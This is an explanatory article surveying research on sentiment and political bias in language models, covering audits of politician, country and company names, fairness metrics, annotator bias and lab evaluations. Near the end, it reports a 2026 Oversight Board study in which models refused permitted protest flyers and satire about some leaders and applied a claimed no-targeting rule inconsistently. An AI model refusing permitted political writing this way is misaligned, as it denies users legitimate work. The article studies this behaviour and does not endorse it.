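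The averages for individuals are more lopsided than those for political groups. The most favoured names included Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought organised crime (+0.14), John F. Kennedy (+0.13) and Jacinda Ardern (+0.12). The least favoured included Adolf Hitler (−0.81), Heinrich Himmler (−0.55), Nick Griffin (−0.36), Marine Le Pen (−0.28) and Donald Trump (−0.23). If the labels count as −1, 0 and +1, Trump's score is equivalent to a label one step lower than average in 23 of every 100 sentences. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found a similar imbalance when models voted on the same motion under different parties' names. Party names that reduced support did so more strongly and consistently than others increased it.

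The prompt may have exaggerated the pattern for politicians. Le Pen was the only far-right politician in its nine labelled examples, and her sentence was labelled negative. Two of the other negative examples were about Angela Merkel. A model could have learned from these examples to judge both women harshly. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), a later and larger study by the same group, used prompts with anonymous examples or none. Le Pen and Trump were still among the five politicians with the lowest scores.

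### Larger models and fictional names

In the 2025 study, the largest Llama and Qwen models had stronger political biases than the smallest ones, and their biases were more alike across languages. They were also more accurate overall. Larger models have plausibly learned more about each politician, including how people write about them. If so, the small Llama model's weaker bias in Arabic would be due more to having learned less about the politicians than to treating them fairly.

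Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the experiment with fictional names to test whether the labels depended on what the models had learned about real politicians. They used GPT-4 to generate a name for each politician that matched the person's gender, birth year and country. The labels became more consistent, accuracy rose slightly in most cases, and the differences between political alignments largely disappeared.

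Some differences remained. Female names averaged +0.03 and male names −0.01, and the models rated Russian and other non-Western names lower. Three of the ten lowest-rated names began with "Vladimir" and two with "Boris". Some of the invented names may have been too close to real ones. Boris Gromov, one of the ten, is also the name of a Soviet general who later governed the Moscow region. But even the lowest average, −0.06, was close to zero compared with the averages for Trump or Le Pen.

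Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that political attributes are the main source of the bias. The control supports a slightly broader claim, because using a fictional name removes all the model's associations with a person, including crimes, scandals and fame. The most favoured name, for example, was that of Falcone, a judge. The experiment shows that reputation matters more than gender or nationality, but it can't show how much of a politician's reputation in the model comes from ideology.

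### When may the name change the verdict?

Some changes of verdict are correct because the name changes what the sentence means. "Once again, he has shown the world what he is capable of" could express admiration or horror, and a reader may need to know who "he" is to tell which. If a senator compares a minister to someone, the sentiment towards the minister depends on whether that person is Churchill or Hitler. A new name can also make a sentence false, and then the sentence has no obvious correct label.

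Elbouanani and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by rejecting any sentence that referred to an event or role specific to the original person, such as one that called Christine Lagarde the director of the IMF. They also rejected sentences that described too specific a relationship with someone else, such as one that used "Merkozy" for Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy. They allowed more general relationships. For example, they kept a sentence in which someone recommended that "Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties", because they judged that another politician could take Mussolini's place.

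That sentence shows that the rules don't guarantee people would choose the same label for every name, although they remove many sentences that a new name would make false. Recommending closer ties between Hitler and Mussolini suggests that they belong together. With Jacinda Ardern in Mussolini's place, the recommendation is bizarre, and a reader might well infer a different attitude towards her. Some of Hitler's −0.81 may therefore come from sentences that people would also read more negatively with his name in them.

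Substitutions of other words can have the same problem. Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, compared about 125,000 pairs of sentences that differed in terms for gender, race or physical characteristics. When one such term changed, the five models changed their labels in 0.58% to 6.05% of pairs, and the two generative models did so more often than the three small classifiers. The researchers count every change as bias. But their list of substitutions includes "CEO" and "Assistant" as a gendered pair, and an investor has good reason to react differently to the resignation of a CEO and that of an assistant. (Two of the classifiers also have identical results in every category, which may be an error in the paper.)

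For the 2026 audit, Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write new sentences whose wording alone is supposed to determine the label. For example, if a country's funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification", its action is not credible, whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. There are about 1,000 sentences for each of twelve tasks, such as judging a company's financial risk or a politician's leadership. The researchers inserted the names of countries, 984 politicians and 1,200 companies, and tested 16 openly available models in English, Russian and Chinese, which produced 1.9 billion data points.

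The approach works best when the text fully determines the answer, which it doesn't always do. One sentence in the financial risk task describes "noticeable delays and irregularities" at a company, and the model must choose between no, low, moderate and high risk. The same delays could be a nuisance for Microsoft but a serious threat to a small supplier. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences they measured may reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfair treatment.

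### A score that can move without changing the label

The 2026 audit measures bias from the model's probabilities instead of its final labels. Each label l has a weight w_l, for example 1 for negative, 2 for neutral and 3 for positive. The score for name e in sentence j is

s(e, j) = Σ_l w_l P(l | e, j).

The researchers then subtract the average score for that sentence across all the names, μ_j, and divide by the standard deviation, σ_j:

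δ(e, j) = (s(e, j) − μ_j) / σ_j.

A name's overall bias score is the average of δ over the sentences and tasks.

Suppose a model gives a neutral sentence an average score of 2.0 across all companies, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For one company, it assigns a probability of 5% to negative, 80% to neutral and 15% to positive. The score is 2.1, so δ is 2, a large positive bias by this measure. But the model would still label the sentence neutral, as it presumably would for most of the other companies.

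In the audit, larger models had an average bias of 0.105, compared with 0.076 for smaller ones. The formula divides by the spread within each sentence, so tiny shifts that always favour the same names can produce a higher figure than large but erratic ones. The result therefore shows that larger models rank names more consistently, but not that they change more labels. The 2025 study is better evidence that larger models also show stronger bias in their labels, although it compared only two pairs of models from the same families.

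In the audit, Sweden had the highest score of any country (+0.62) and North Korea the lowest (−1.26). The audit's strength is that the pattern held across text sources, languages and prompts. Scores from the new sentences correlated strongly with scores from real news, tweets and financial texts, so the pattern isn't just a product of GPT-5.1's writing. Prompting in Chinese or Russian didn't remove the preference for Western countries, and Chinese and Russian names received lower scores in their own languages than in English.

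The direction of a bias can depend on the task, so a single sentiment score per name would hide differences between tasks. Israel scored above average on three of the four tasks for countries, but −0.427 when models judged breaches of international law. Financial companies scored above average when models judged product quality, but below average when models looked for regulatory violations.

### Companies

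Language models showed preferences between companies before chat models did. Chuang and Yang (2022), in *Buy Tesla, Sell Ford*, tested BERT and FinBERT, a version trained on financial texts, on the names of 2,653 American companies. They left a blank before the company's name in "We should … the Tesla stock" and compared the probabilities of "buy" and "sell". On average, FinBERT gave "buy" more than 90% of the two words' combined probability.

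This lean towards "buy" may reflect how often analysts recommend buying, so it isn't evidence of a preference for particular companies. Differences between industries are more informative, and they were small. Financial companies were the least favoured in both models, but their probability of "buy" was less than one percentage point below that of other companies. The sentence also contains no news about the company, so the test measures an association but doesn't show that it would distort how a model reads a real report.

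Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, did use real reports. They collected descriptions of financial results that companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange had published between 2019 and 2023. Seven models rated each text from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with a prompt that named the company and once with a prompt that didn't. The bias is the difference between the ratings:

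β = score with the company name − score without it.

A rating of 4 with the name and 3 without it gives a bias of +1. The percentages in the table come from the paper's counts of each difference.

| Model | Texts with two valid ratings | Higher with name (%) | Lower with name (%) | Any change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10,249 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 17.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10,241 | 15.7 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
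| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10,240 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10,249 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9,950 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10,192 | 3.0 | 16.2 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1,876 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Almost all the ratings that changed moved by one point. Nakagawa and colleagues say that roughly 10% to 20% of ratings changed, which fits five of the models but not GPT-3.5 or Qwen. We can learn little from Qwen's low figure because the model gave two valid ratings for fewer than a fifth of the texts.

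Nakagawa and colleagues also conclude that better models have less bias. GPT-4o did change fewer ratings than GPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fewer than the lighter Haiku, but Gemini Pro changed more than the lighter Flash. Their conclusion seems to conflict with the results for politicians, where larger models were more biased, but the measures differ. Nakagawa and colleagues count every change, including erratic ones, while averaging over hundreds of sentences about Le Pen cancels erratic changes and keeps the systematic ones. A stronger model could vary less from one prompt to the next and still have a larger systematic bias between names.

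It's also uncertain how many of the changes are related to particular companies. Adding any company's name makes the prompt longer and more specific, which could shift the rating by itself. Haiku lowered its rating five times as often as it raised it, which looks more like a general reaction to the longer prompt than thousands of separate opinions about Japanese companies. Comparing one company's name with another's, or with an invented one, would separate the two effects. On the other hand, the version without a name may still reveal the company, which would make the measured bias too small. The paper's example report, from Nissan, mentions "The Nissan Group" in the text.

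More recent results confirm that a missing name isn't a neutral baseline. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) measured whether five models leaned towards buying or selling shares. Of all the methods tested, removing the company's name brought Llama-4-Scout closest to balance. But Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B were nearly balanced to begin with, and removing the name made them lean towards buying.

Nakagawa and colleagues found no type of company that all the models favoured. They write that GPT-3.5 judged smaller companies more negatively when given their names, but in their figures the companies with a positive bias were smaller on average than those with a negative one. GPT-4o and Qwen instead favoured larger companies.

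### Could a biased rating move a share price?

The same study models a market in which a fraction μ of investors rely on biased ratings. These investors misjudge the next price of a share by β̂ on average. If r is the return on a safe investment, this long-term misjudgement adds μβ̂/r to the share's price. For example, if 10% of investors expect a price 0.01 too high and r is 5%, the price rises by 0.1 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.02, on a scale where the safe asset costs 1. Other terms in the model can offset this, including one for the extra risk that unpredictable bias creates. β̂ is an error in price, so a one-point change on the rating scale can't simply replace it.

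The researchers then looked at real share prices after the reports came out. They compared companies with a positive bias and companies with a negative bias for each of the seven models, over four periods of up to 60 trading days. Only three of the 28 differences were significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce. Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that the bias had moved prices, because investors may not have traded on these ratings.

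The verdict might instead change because the model's training data contained useful information about the company. A model trained on text from 2023 may have learned how a company fared after publishing a report in 2020, which would make its ratings of that report look more accurate than they could have been at the time. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) therefore hides the company's name and stock symbol before a model scores analysts' reports, to limit the use of such information.

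The 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues avoids the problem of a missing name by comparing companies in the same sentences. Google had the highest score (+0.82), followed by Microsoft (+0.69), and Western companies scored higher on average than those from the Global South. PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, had the lowest score (−0.59). TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima nuclear plant, scored −0.28. These companies' histories might be relevant to an investor, but they don't change the meaning of a sentence about a different event. The audit covers only open models, so it doesn't show whether current GPT, Claude or Gemini models have the same biases.

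### Does the bias come from pre-training?

Pre-training is a plausible source of the bias, since it exposes a model to far more opinions about people and companies than any labelled dataset does. Chen and colleagues blamed it for the errors on neutral texts and argued that fine-tuning only hides the bias. The results with fictional names support part of this view. The models in that experiment were not fine-tuned on the 1,319 politicians, so most of their information about these politicians must have come from earlier training.

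The 2026 audit also found the same general preferences in base models, which have only been pre-trained, and in instruction-tuned versions, which have been trained further to follow users' requests. Instruction tuning reduced the bias without changing its direction. The size of the reduction is unclear because the paper gives average scores of 0.432 before tuning and 0.346 after, but prints the same two numbers for a separate comparison of variation between languages.

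Yet a model without pre-training can be more biased. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) adapted Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. They compared BERT models with a bag-of-words support vector machine, a simpler classifier that gives each word a weight and ignores word order. Both learned to rate Amazon reviews from 1 to 5 from the same labelled examples, but only BERT was pre-trained.

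The researchers measured bias as the average difference between a model's ratings for two versions of a sentence, such as one about a man and one about a woman. The bag-of-words classifiers were the most biased in every language, for both gender and race or immigrant status, though not always against women or the minority group. When mentioning a minority changed the classifier's verdict, the rating often went from very positive to very negative in German, and from neutral to very negative in Japanese. The BERT models made many smaller changes, such as from neutral to negative, and some of these favoured the minority, which partly cancelled out the changes against it.

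The difference makes sense given how the classifiers work. If a word for Turkish people appears in only a few reviews, and most of those are complaints, a bag-of-words classifier can give it a strongly negative weight. That weight applies in every sentence containing the word. Pre-training exposes a model to the word in many other contexts, so a handful of reviews should have less influence on the model.

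Some of the measured bias may come from the choice of words. In German, the researchers compared "dem Türken" (the Turkish man) with a plain "ihm" (him), because naming the majority group would sound unnatural. A difference in a model's output could therefore come from the mention of Turkish people in particular or of any nationality. The comparison between BERT and the simpler classifier is still fair, because both classified the same sentences. It shows that pre-training can reduce the total bias compared with learning from a small labelled set alone, though pre-training may still add some bias of its own.

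Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared systems entered in a competition with a bag-of-words system trained only on the competition's labelled tweets. The bag-of-words system's ratings differed slightly by race and gender, so the labelled tweets must have contained some bias. But the racial differences were below 0.002, and its sentiment ratings were more positive for African American names, whereas those of most competing systems were more positive for European American names. The competing systems could also use word vectors, sentiment lexicons and other data, which may be the source of their racial bias.

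### Bias from the people who label the texts

A model can also learn the opinions of the people who labelled its training examples. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) investigated this in a Polish model they had built. Twenty annotators, all psychology students, had rated the emotions in 10,000 texts, mostly political posts from social media. The researchers fine-tuned a Polish version of RoBERTa on about 8,000 of these texts, then had it rate the names of 24 well-known politicians from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive).

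The names alone received ratings from 42.3 to 56.6. Politicians from the coalition then in power, Zjednoczona Prawica, tended to score lowest. Party and gender together explained about two thirds of the variation between names. Putting the names into neutral sentences increased the differences between politicians. Politically charged sentences reduced them, so a name again mattered less when the rest of the sentence carried more sentiment.

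To find the source, Plisiecki and colleagues removed the 459 texts that mentioned any of these politicians, less than 6% of the training set, and retrained the model. The table shows how many points higher each opposition group scored than the ruling coalition, after adjusting for gender.

| Group | Original model | Without texts mentioning the politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Koalicja Obywatelska (centre) | 5.8 | 1.6 |
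| Trzecia Droga (centre-right) | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Konfederacja (right to far right) | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Nowa Lewica (left) | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The gaps shrank by between a third and three quarters, and the differences between parties were no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. The exact figures are uncertain because the analysis included only 22 politicians, two of them women, but the labelled texts clearly contributed much of the bias.

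It's harder to say whether the annotators' own politics were responsible. The researchers had told them to rate the emotion in the text, not their reaction to it. Fifteen of the twenty later answered two questions about their views. All supported gay people's freedom to live as they choose, but they disagreed on whether the government should reduce income differences. The left-wing party scored lower than the far-right one, though it should have scored well above it if progressive views had driven the ratings. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have disliked the government more than they favoured any ideology.

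But the posts could have been more hostile to the government, in which case accurate labels would have taught the model the same association. The researchers tried to account for this by including the average rating of the texts that mentioned each politician, and the party differences barely changed. Those ratings came from the same annotators, though, so they aren't an independent measure of what the posts said. A better test would have one group rate the posts with the politicians' names visible and another rate them with the names hidden.

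Other research makes it plausible that annotators' opinions affect their labels. Plisiecki and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, who found that people coding political texts were more likely to read a sentence as supporting immigration if they believed it came from a left-wing party. Human labels can therefore contain the same error that researchers are looking for in the model, and a model that reproduces those labels would look accurate.

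The remaining gaps in the Polish model could come from RoBERTa's pre-training or from training texts that refer to the politicians indirectly. Removing every such text is difficult. The training texts mentioned Jarosław Kaczyński more than any other politician, and after the researchers removed the ones that mentioned him, the set still included tweets about Lech Kaczyński, his twin brother and a former president from the same party.

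## Does a word's sentiment colour the text a model writes?

GPT-2's texts about a friend who is a baker tended to be more positive than its texts about a friend who is an accountant. In one text about a baker, the friends have baked a cake from scratch. In one about an accountant, they cancel some engagements because of hefty fees. Huang and colleagues scored all the texts with Google's sentiment service, and the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

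### The distance between two sets of scores

One way to compare the sets is to choose a threshold τ, call every text with a higher score positive, and subtract one share of positive texts from the other. If S(x) is the score of a text that continues prompt x, and x̃ is the same prompt with the other occupation, the gap is

|P(S(x) > τ) − P(S(x̃) > τ)|.

The result depends on the threshold, and there is no obvious one to choose. Huang and colleagues therefore average the gap over all thresholds between 0 and 1:

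W = ∫₀¹ |P(S(x) > τ) − P(S(x̃) > τ)| dτ.

This average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance the scores in one set must move to turn it into the other. A score that moves from 0.3 to 0.5, for example, crosses every threshold in that 0.2 range. The average distance the scores move therefore equals the share of scores that cross each threshold, averaged over all thresholds.

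At any threshold, the share of scores that must cross is at least the difference between the two sets' shares above it. Matching the scores by rank, lowest to lowest and highest to highest, keeps crossings to that minimum because no two scores cross the same threshold in opposite directions. The smallest average movement therefore equals the average of this difference across thresholds.

Suppose four texts about one occupation score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four about another score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. When the scores are matched by rank, each pair differs by 0.2, so the distance is 0.2. Averaging the gap in the share of positive texts over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the same result. Below 0.2, every text counts as positive, so the gap is zero. From 0.2 up to 1.0, the second set always has one more positive text out of four, a gap of 0.25. This range covers 80% of the scale, so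 the average gap is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

The distance has no sign, so 0.13 alone doesn't show which occupation's texts were more positive. It also reflects differences other than those in the average. If every text about one occupation scores 0.5, while half the texts about another score 0 and half score 1, the averages are equal but the distance is 0.5. The averages can never differ by more than the distance, so the baker's texts were at most 0.13 more positive on average. Two samples of text from the same prompt also differ a little by chance, so small distances mean little unless the samples are large.

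### Ten prompts for every term

Huang and colleagues used this distance to test 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names. They wrote ten sentence openings for each category, such as "My friend from <Country> told me that" and "My coworker, <Name>, is a". Each model generated 1,000 continuations for every combination of term and opening, for a total of 100,000 texts about countries, 290,000 about occupations and 340,000 about names.

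They summarise the results in two scores, both of which are lower for a fairer model. The individual fairness score compares every pair of terms in the same sentence and averages the distances. With M openings and K terms, it is

I.F. = 2 / (M·K·(K − 1)) × Σ_m Σ_{a<b} W(P_{m,a}, P_{m,b}),

where P_{m,a} is the distribution of scores for opening m with term a. For 29 occupations and ten openings, this is an average of 4,060 distances.

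The group fairness score first pools the texts from all ten openings. It then compares each group's distribution P_a with the distribution P_all for all the texts together:

G.F. = (1/K) Σ_a W(P_a, P_all).

Here K is the number of groups. Each country or occupation is its own group, while the first names form two groups, male and female. In the example with four texts per occupation, each set is 0.1 from the pooled scores, so the group score is 0.1 and the individual score is 0.2.

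The two scores can also differ for a more important reason. A model may write more warmly about bakers than accountants after half of the openings and less warmly after the other half. Pooling can hide these differences, but the individual score still counts them.

GPT-2 scored worse in most comparisons than two models that Huang and colleagues trained, one on news and one on Wikipedia. They suggest that the web text GPT-2 was trained on may be responsible. GPT-2 was also the largest of the three, with 1.5 billion parameters against 708 million and 257 million, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text.

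Huang and colleagues first tried a long list of countries, then kept the ten that tended to produce the most positive or most negative text: Syria, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, Iraq, Denmark, Iceland, Finland, Chile and Italy. This is sensible for testing whether a remedy works, but the country scores need particular care because the average distance among these ten is probably much larger than the distance between two countries picked at random.

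### Can a biased classifier measure bias?

All these scores depend on a sentiment classifier, and classifiers have biases of their own. If the classifier gives a lower score to any sentence that mentions Libya, a language model that writes otherwise identical text about Libya and Iceland will appear biased. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's results for more than 200 sentiment systems make this a realistic worry.

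Huang and colleagues tried to deal with this by using three scorers. Besides Google's service, they used a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews and a simple count of opinion words. If a text has p positive and n negative words from a fixed list, the count gives it a score of p / (p + n), or 0.5 if it has neither. Three positive words and one negative word give 0.75. "Libya" and "accountant" aren't on the list, so they can't lower the score themselves. But the word count was less accurate, classifying 69.6% of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 92.7% for BERT.

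On 100 generated sentences, the correlations with human ratings were 0.75 for Google's service, 0.79 for BERT and 0.67 for the word count. All three therefore measure something like sentiment, but the correlations are only weak evidence that the scorers are unbiased. A scorer that always subtracted 0.05 from sentences about Libya could still correlate strongly with human ratings across a mixed sample. The human raters could also see the country or occupation, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

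A smaller test, in which people did all the scoring, is more persuasive. They rated 50 continuations of "You are a designer, and you" and 50 of the same opening with "an accountant", all from the model trained on news. The distance between the two sets of ratings was 0.333, and for "Libya is" and "Iceland is" it was 0.291. Samples of 50 produce some distance by chance, but rarely this much. The difference between Libya and Iceland therefore isn't just an error by the scoring software, although people may also judge a sentence more harshly when it is about Libya. Hiding the country's name from the raters would have helped to rule that out.

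### Positive wording and respect

Even a perfectly accurate sentiment score can miss what a text implies about the people in it. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years", where XYZ stands for a member of some group. Two popular sentiment programs rated the sentence neutral. GPT-2 wrote it about a Black man, but continued the same opening about a White man with "a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor".

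Sheng and colleagues propose measuring regard instead, meaning how positively or negatively a text makes a reader see a particular group. A sentence can have positive sentiment and negative regard, as in "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", or the reverse, as in "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone". Similarly, in the accountant example, a story in which two friends cancel their plans over hefty fees is unhappy, but it needn't lower anyone's opinion of accountants.

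To compare the measures, Sheng and colleagues had three people rate each of 360 generated sentences for sentiment and regard. They replaced every mention of a group with XYZ, so the raters couldn't react to the group. Half of the openings were about respect, such as "XYZ was known for", and half about occupations, such as "XYZ worked as". The table shows the correlations for the 302 sentences with a clear majority rating of positive, neutral or negative.

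| Measures compared | Respect | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Models tend to continue prompts about respect with adjectives describing people, and a kind adjective is usually both positive and respectful. Sentences about jobs use more neutral words, so a reader has to know how society views the job to judge whether the sentence is respectful.

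The correlations may be higher than they would be in ordinary generated text. For each opening and group, Sheng and colleagues selected three sentences that VADER rated positive and three it rated negative. This left out the sentences rated neutral, whose wording is least informative about regard.

A BERT classifier trained to detect regard labelled 500 GPT-2 texts for each combination of group and type of opening. Text about respect was more negative for Black people, men and gay people than for White people, women and straight people. Text about occupations was more negative for women than for men, partly because "prostitute" appeared so often. The gaps in negative text were wider for regard than for VADER's sentiment scores, so a test based on sentiment alone could underestimate the bias. The classifier was trained on only 212 sentences and was right about four times in five, but the sentences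 rated by people showed similar trends.

### Laboratories test their own models

Developers soon added sentiment tests to the papers that introduced their models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues measured sentiment by race, citing Huang and colleagues as a reason to do so. They generated 800 texts from each of several openings, such as "The {race} man was very", and used SentiWordNet to score the words that appeared disproportionately often with each race, on a scale from −100 to 100. "Asian" had the highest average score in three of the seven models, and "Black" had the lowest in five. The differences were slightly smaller in larger models.

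Brown and colleagues warn that their prompts steered the models towards the subject of race. They also point out that a discussion of slavery will contain many negative words, whatever its attitude to Black people. Counting negative words can't distinguish a text that insults a group from one that describes an injustice against it.

Some of this pattern is already in the text that models learn from. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, measured the sentiment of words near phrases like "black man" and "white woman". The average was negative for every racial group and lowest for "black", at −0.15. The paper suggests that news reports often mention race when they describe a suspect. The four words most strongly associated with "black" included "criminal" and "unarmed". "Unarmed" probably comes from reports of shootings where the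 person described is the victim.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) used SentiWordNet to score text written by a model with 530 billion parameters. Text about Black people had considerably more negative and less positive sentiment than text about Asian or White people, and the paper calls the bias severe. This test averaged the scores of every word in a text, whereas OpenAI's used only the words that set one race apart from the others. Leaving out the vocabulary that all the texts share makes differences look larger, so the sizes of the gaps in the two papers aren't comparable.

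*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher models, followed Huang and colleagues more closely. The researchers used a classifier to score the sentiment of whole texts about different races, religions, countries and occupations. They also included prompts that named no group, such as "The person could" alongside "The Christian person could". Writers often leave a majority group unmentioned, so the phrase "White person" is more likely to appear in a text about race than in a text about someone who happens to be white. Comparing "White" with "Black" may therefore miss how the model writes about people whose race isn't mentioned.

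Certain groups had notably lower average scores, but the tests showed no clear trend with model size. *Scaling Language Models* acknowledges weaknesses in such tests. In a related test of gender and occupation, changing "was" to "is" in the prompt altered the trends. Ten openings written by one research team, as in Huang and colleagues' evaluation, are therefore a fairly narrow basis for a general claim about a model.

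### Words for 250,000 politicians

A much larger test is possible with politicians' names because public databases list so many of them. Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023; preprint 2021) collected about 250,000 from Wikidata for *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*. They put a blank next to each name and recorded the adjectives and verbs to which models such as BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet gave the highest probability. The test covered seven languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

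In English, words about looks and private life were strongly associated with women. The published association scores imply that over nine in ten uses of "blonde" were for women, though women make up only 18% of the English names. "Divorced", "pregnant" and "fragile" were also typical of women, while "fascist" and "bolshevik" were typical of men.

Stańczak and colleagues then used sentiment lexicons to classify the 100 adjectives most strongly associated with each gender. For multilingual BERT in English, they estimated that about 40% of the adjectives typical of men were negative, compared with 30% of those typical of women. In Hindi, the figures were 30% for men and 35% for women. For French, the paper is inconsistent about which gender had more negative adjectives, but its estimates are higher for women, at 39% compared with 33% for men.

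The English result, which looks like a bias in favour of women, shows why sentiment and regard need separate measures. The positive words most typical of women included "beautiful", "lovely" and "sweet", while those for men included "bold" and "independent". All of these words count as positive in a sentiment lexicon, but "lovely" is much less useful than "bold" to someone running for office.

These percentages describe only the words that most distinguish men from women, so they exaggerate how differently a model would usually describe the two. Stańczak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's words may reflect how speakers of a language see particular politicians. They averaged over thousands of names to reduce that problem, but their test can't hold a politician's record constant, as a test with interchangeable first names can.

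They conclude that larger models aren't significantly more biased, but one of their results doesn't fit this well. From the smallest version of ALBERT to the largest, the share of negative words rose by 10 percentage points for men but only 1 point for women, which widened the gap between them.

### Criticism of leaders in 2026

Current chat models can also refuse to write a text, which a sentiment score can't capture. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, studied such refusals in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Euronews reported on the study in July 2026 in *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones*.

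In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. It compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, it asked about a named leader, an office such as "the President", an institution and the government in general. It put seven requests about each of these to every model, repeated each request five times, and obtained 13,524 responses.

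Two of the requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests about the places with freer speech and 34% about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote all five flyers against both Donald Trump and King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman. It refused four of five flyers against Turkey's president, once saying that it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country". It didn't follow this rule consistently, since it wrote the flyers against Trump.

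The study measures whether models will criticise a subject, not the sentiment of what they write. The Board's classifiers decided whether a model had produced the flyer or limerick, but didn't score how harsh it was. A refusal isn't praise either, since a model may decline to criticise the Thai king because it has learned that doing so is illegal in Thailand. Several refusals cited such laws, but the Board warns that a model's stated reasons aren't reliable evidence of the real cause.

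Euronews' headline also differs from the study in two ways. It calls the group with freer speech "Western", although that group includes Japan, Taiwan and Chile. And the Board tested the underlying models through developer interfaces, with the cloud providers' extra content filters switched off, so the results may not match what users see in the companies' own chatbots.

The Board also made three requests that come closer to measuring an attitude. They asked for a yes or no on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them. The models refused 41% of these requests for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the authorities in places with freer speech, but also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against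 the authorities in restrictive places. Answers about job performance didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

Concern for the user's safety explains the models' answers about support and protest better than more positive sentiment towards one group of governments, which should have made both sets of answers favour the same side. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for the other places.

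Some individual models did show strong preferences. DeepSeek-V3 answered favourably about China's authorities in all 60 of its responses, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable to Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time, so it wasn't equally lenient towards every restrictive government. Still, yes-or-no answers don't measure how warmly a model would write when not asked for its opinion.

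A test of sentiment would instead make a neutral request, such as for a short profile of each leader, and compare the wording. It would have to count refusals separately, because if a model refused whenever it would otherwise have written something harsh about a leader, the remaining texts about that leader would look misleadingly positive.

### When is unequal sentiment accurate?

A model shouldn't necessarily describe two leaders equally warmly, because one of them may have jailed journalists. Similarly, Gopher often used words like "flee" and "escape" when it wrote about Syria, and *Scaling Language Models* cautions that forcing equal sentiment across countries could erase historical and political context. For example, describing Syria in 2015 as cheerfully as Denmark would have been inaccurate.

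The right sentiment depends on what the text is about, which varies across Huang and colleagues' openings for countries. A mention of war is reasonable after "I saw news about Syria today, and", but there is much less reason for a gloomy continuation after "A musician from Syria is coming next week, and". Their fairness scores weight both openings equally, so a model could score poorly either for describing the news accurately or for portraying every Syrian musician as a refugee. Reporting the distances for each opening separately would help distinguish these cases.

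Occupations raise a similar difficulty. Part of the difference in sentiment between the baker and the accountant must come from the subjects that go with their jobs, since people generally like cake more than tax. A model that never mentioned either subject would be fairer by this measure, but its text would have little to do with the job. The difference becomes a bias about people when the model makes the accountant duller or less kind than the baker, and a measure of regard would detect that better than a measure of sentiment. Subject matter does not justify a consistent difference between coworkers called "Jake" and "Jamal".

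A difference in sentiment can match the training text and still be inaccurate. If news reports mention race mainly when they describe suspects, a model that faithfully reproduces their wording can give a false impression of Black people in general. For the prompt "Working as a baker is", surveys of how bakers feel about their jobs would be a better standard than the words that often appear near "baker" online.

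A difference that is accurate on average can also be wrong for the person a text is about. Many Syrians fled the war, so a short story about one who did is plausible. But if a company uses a model to write introductions for new employees, and the model hints at hardship whenever someone comes from Syria, it is inventing details about their lives.

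## How does adversarial training against a sentiment lexicon work?

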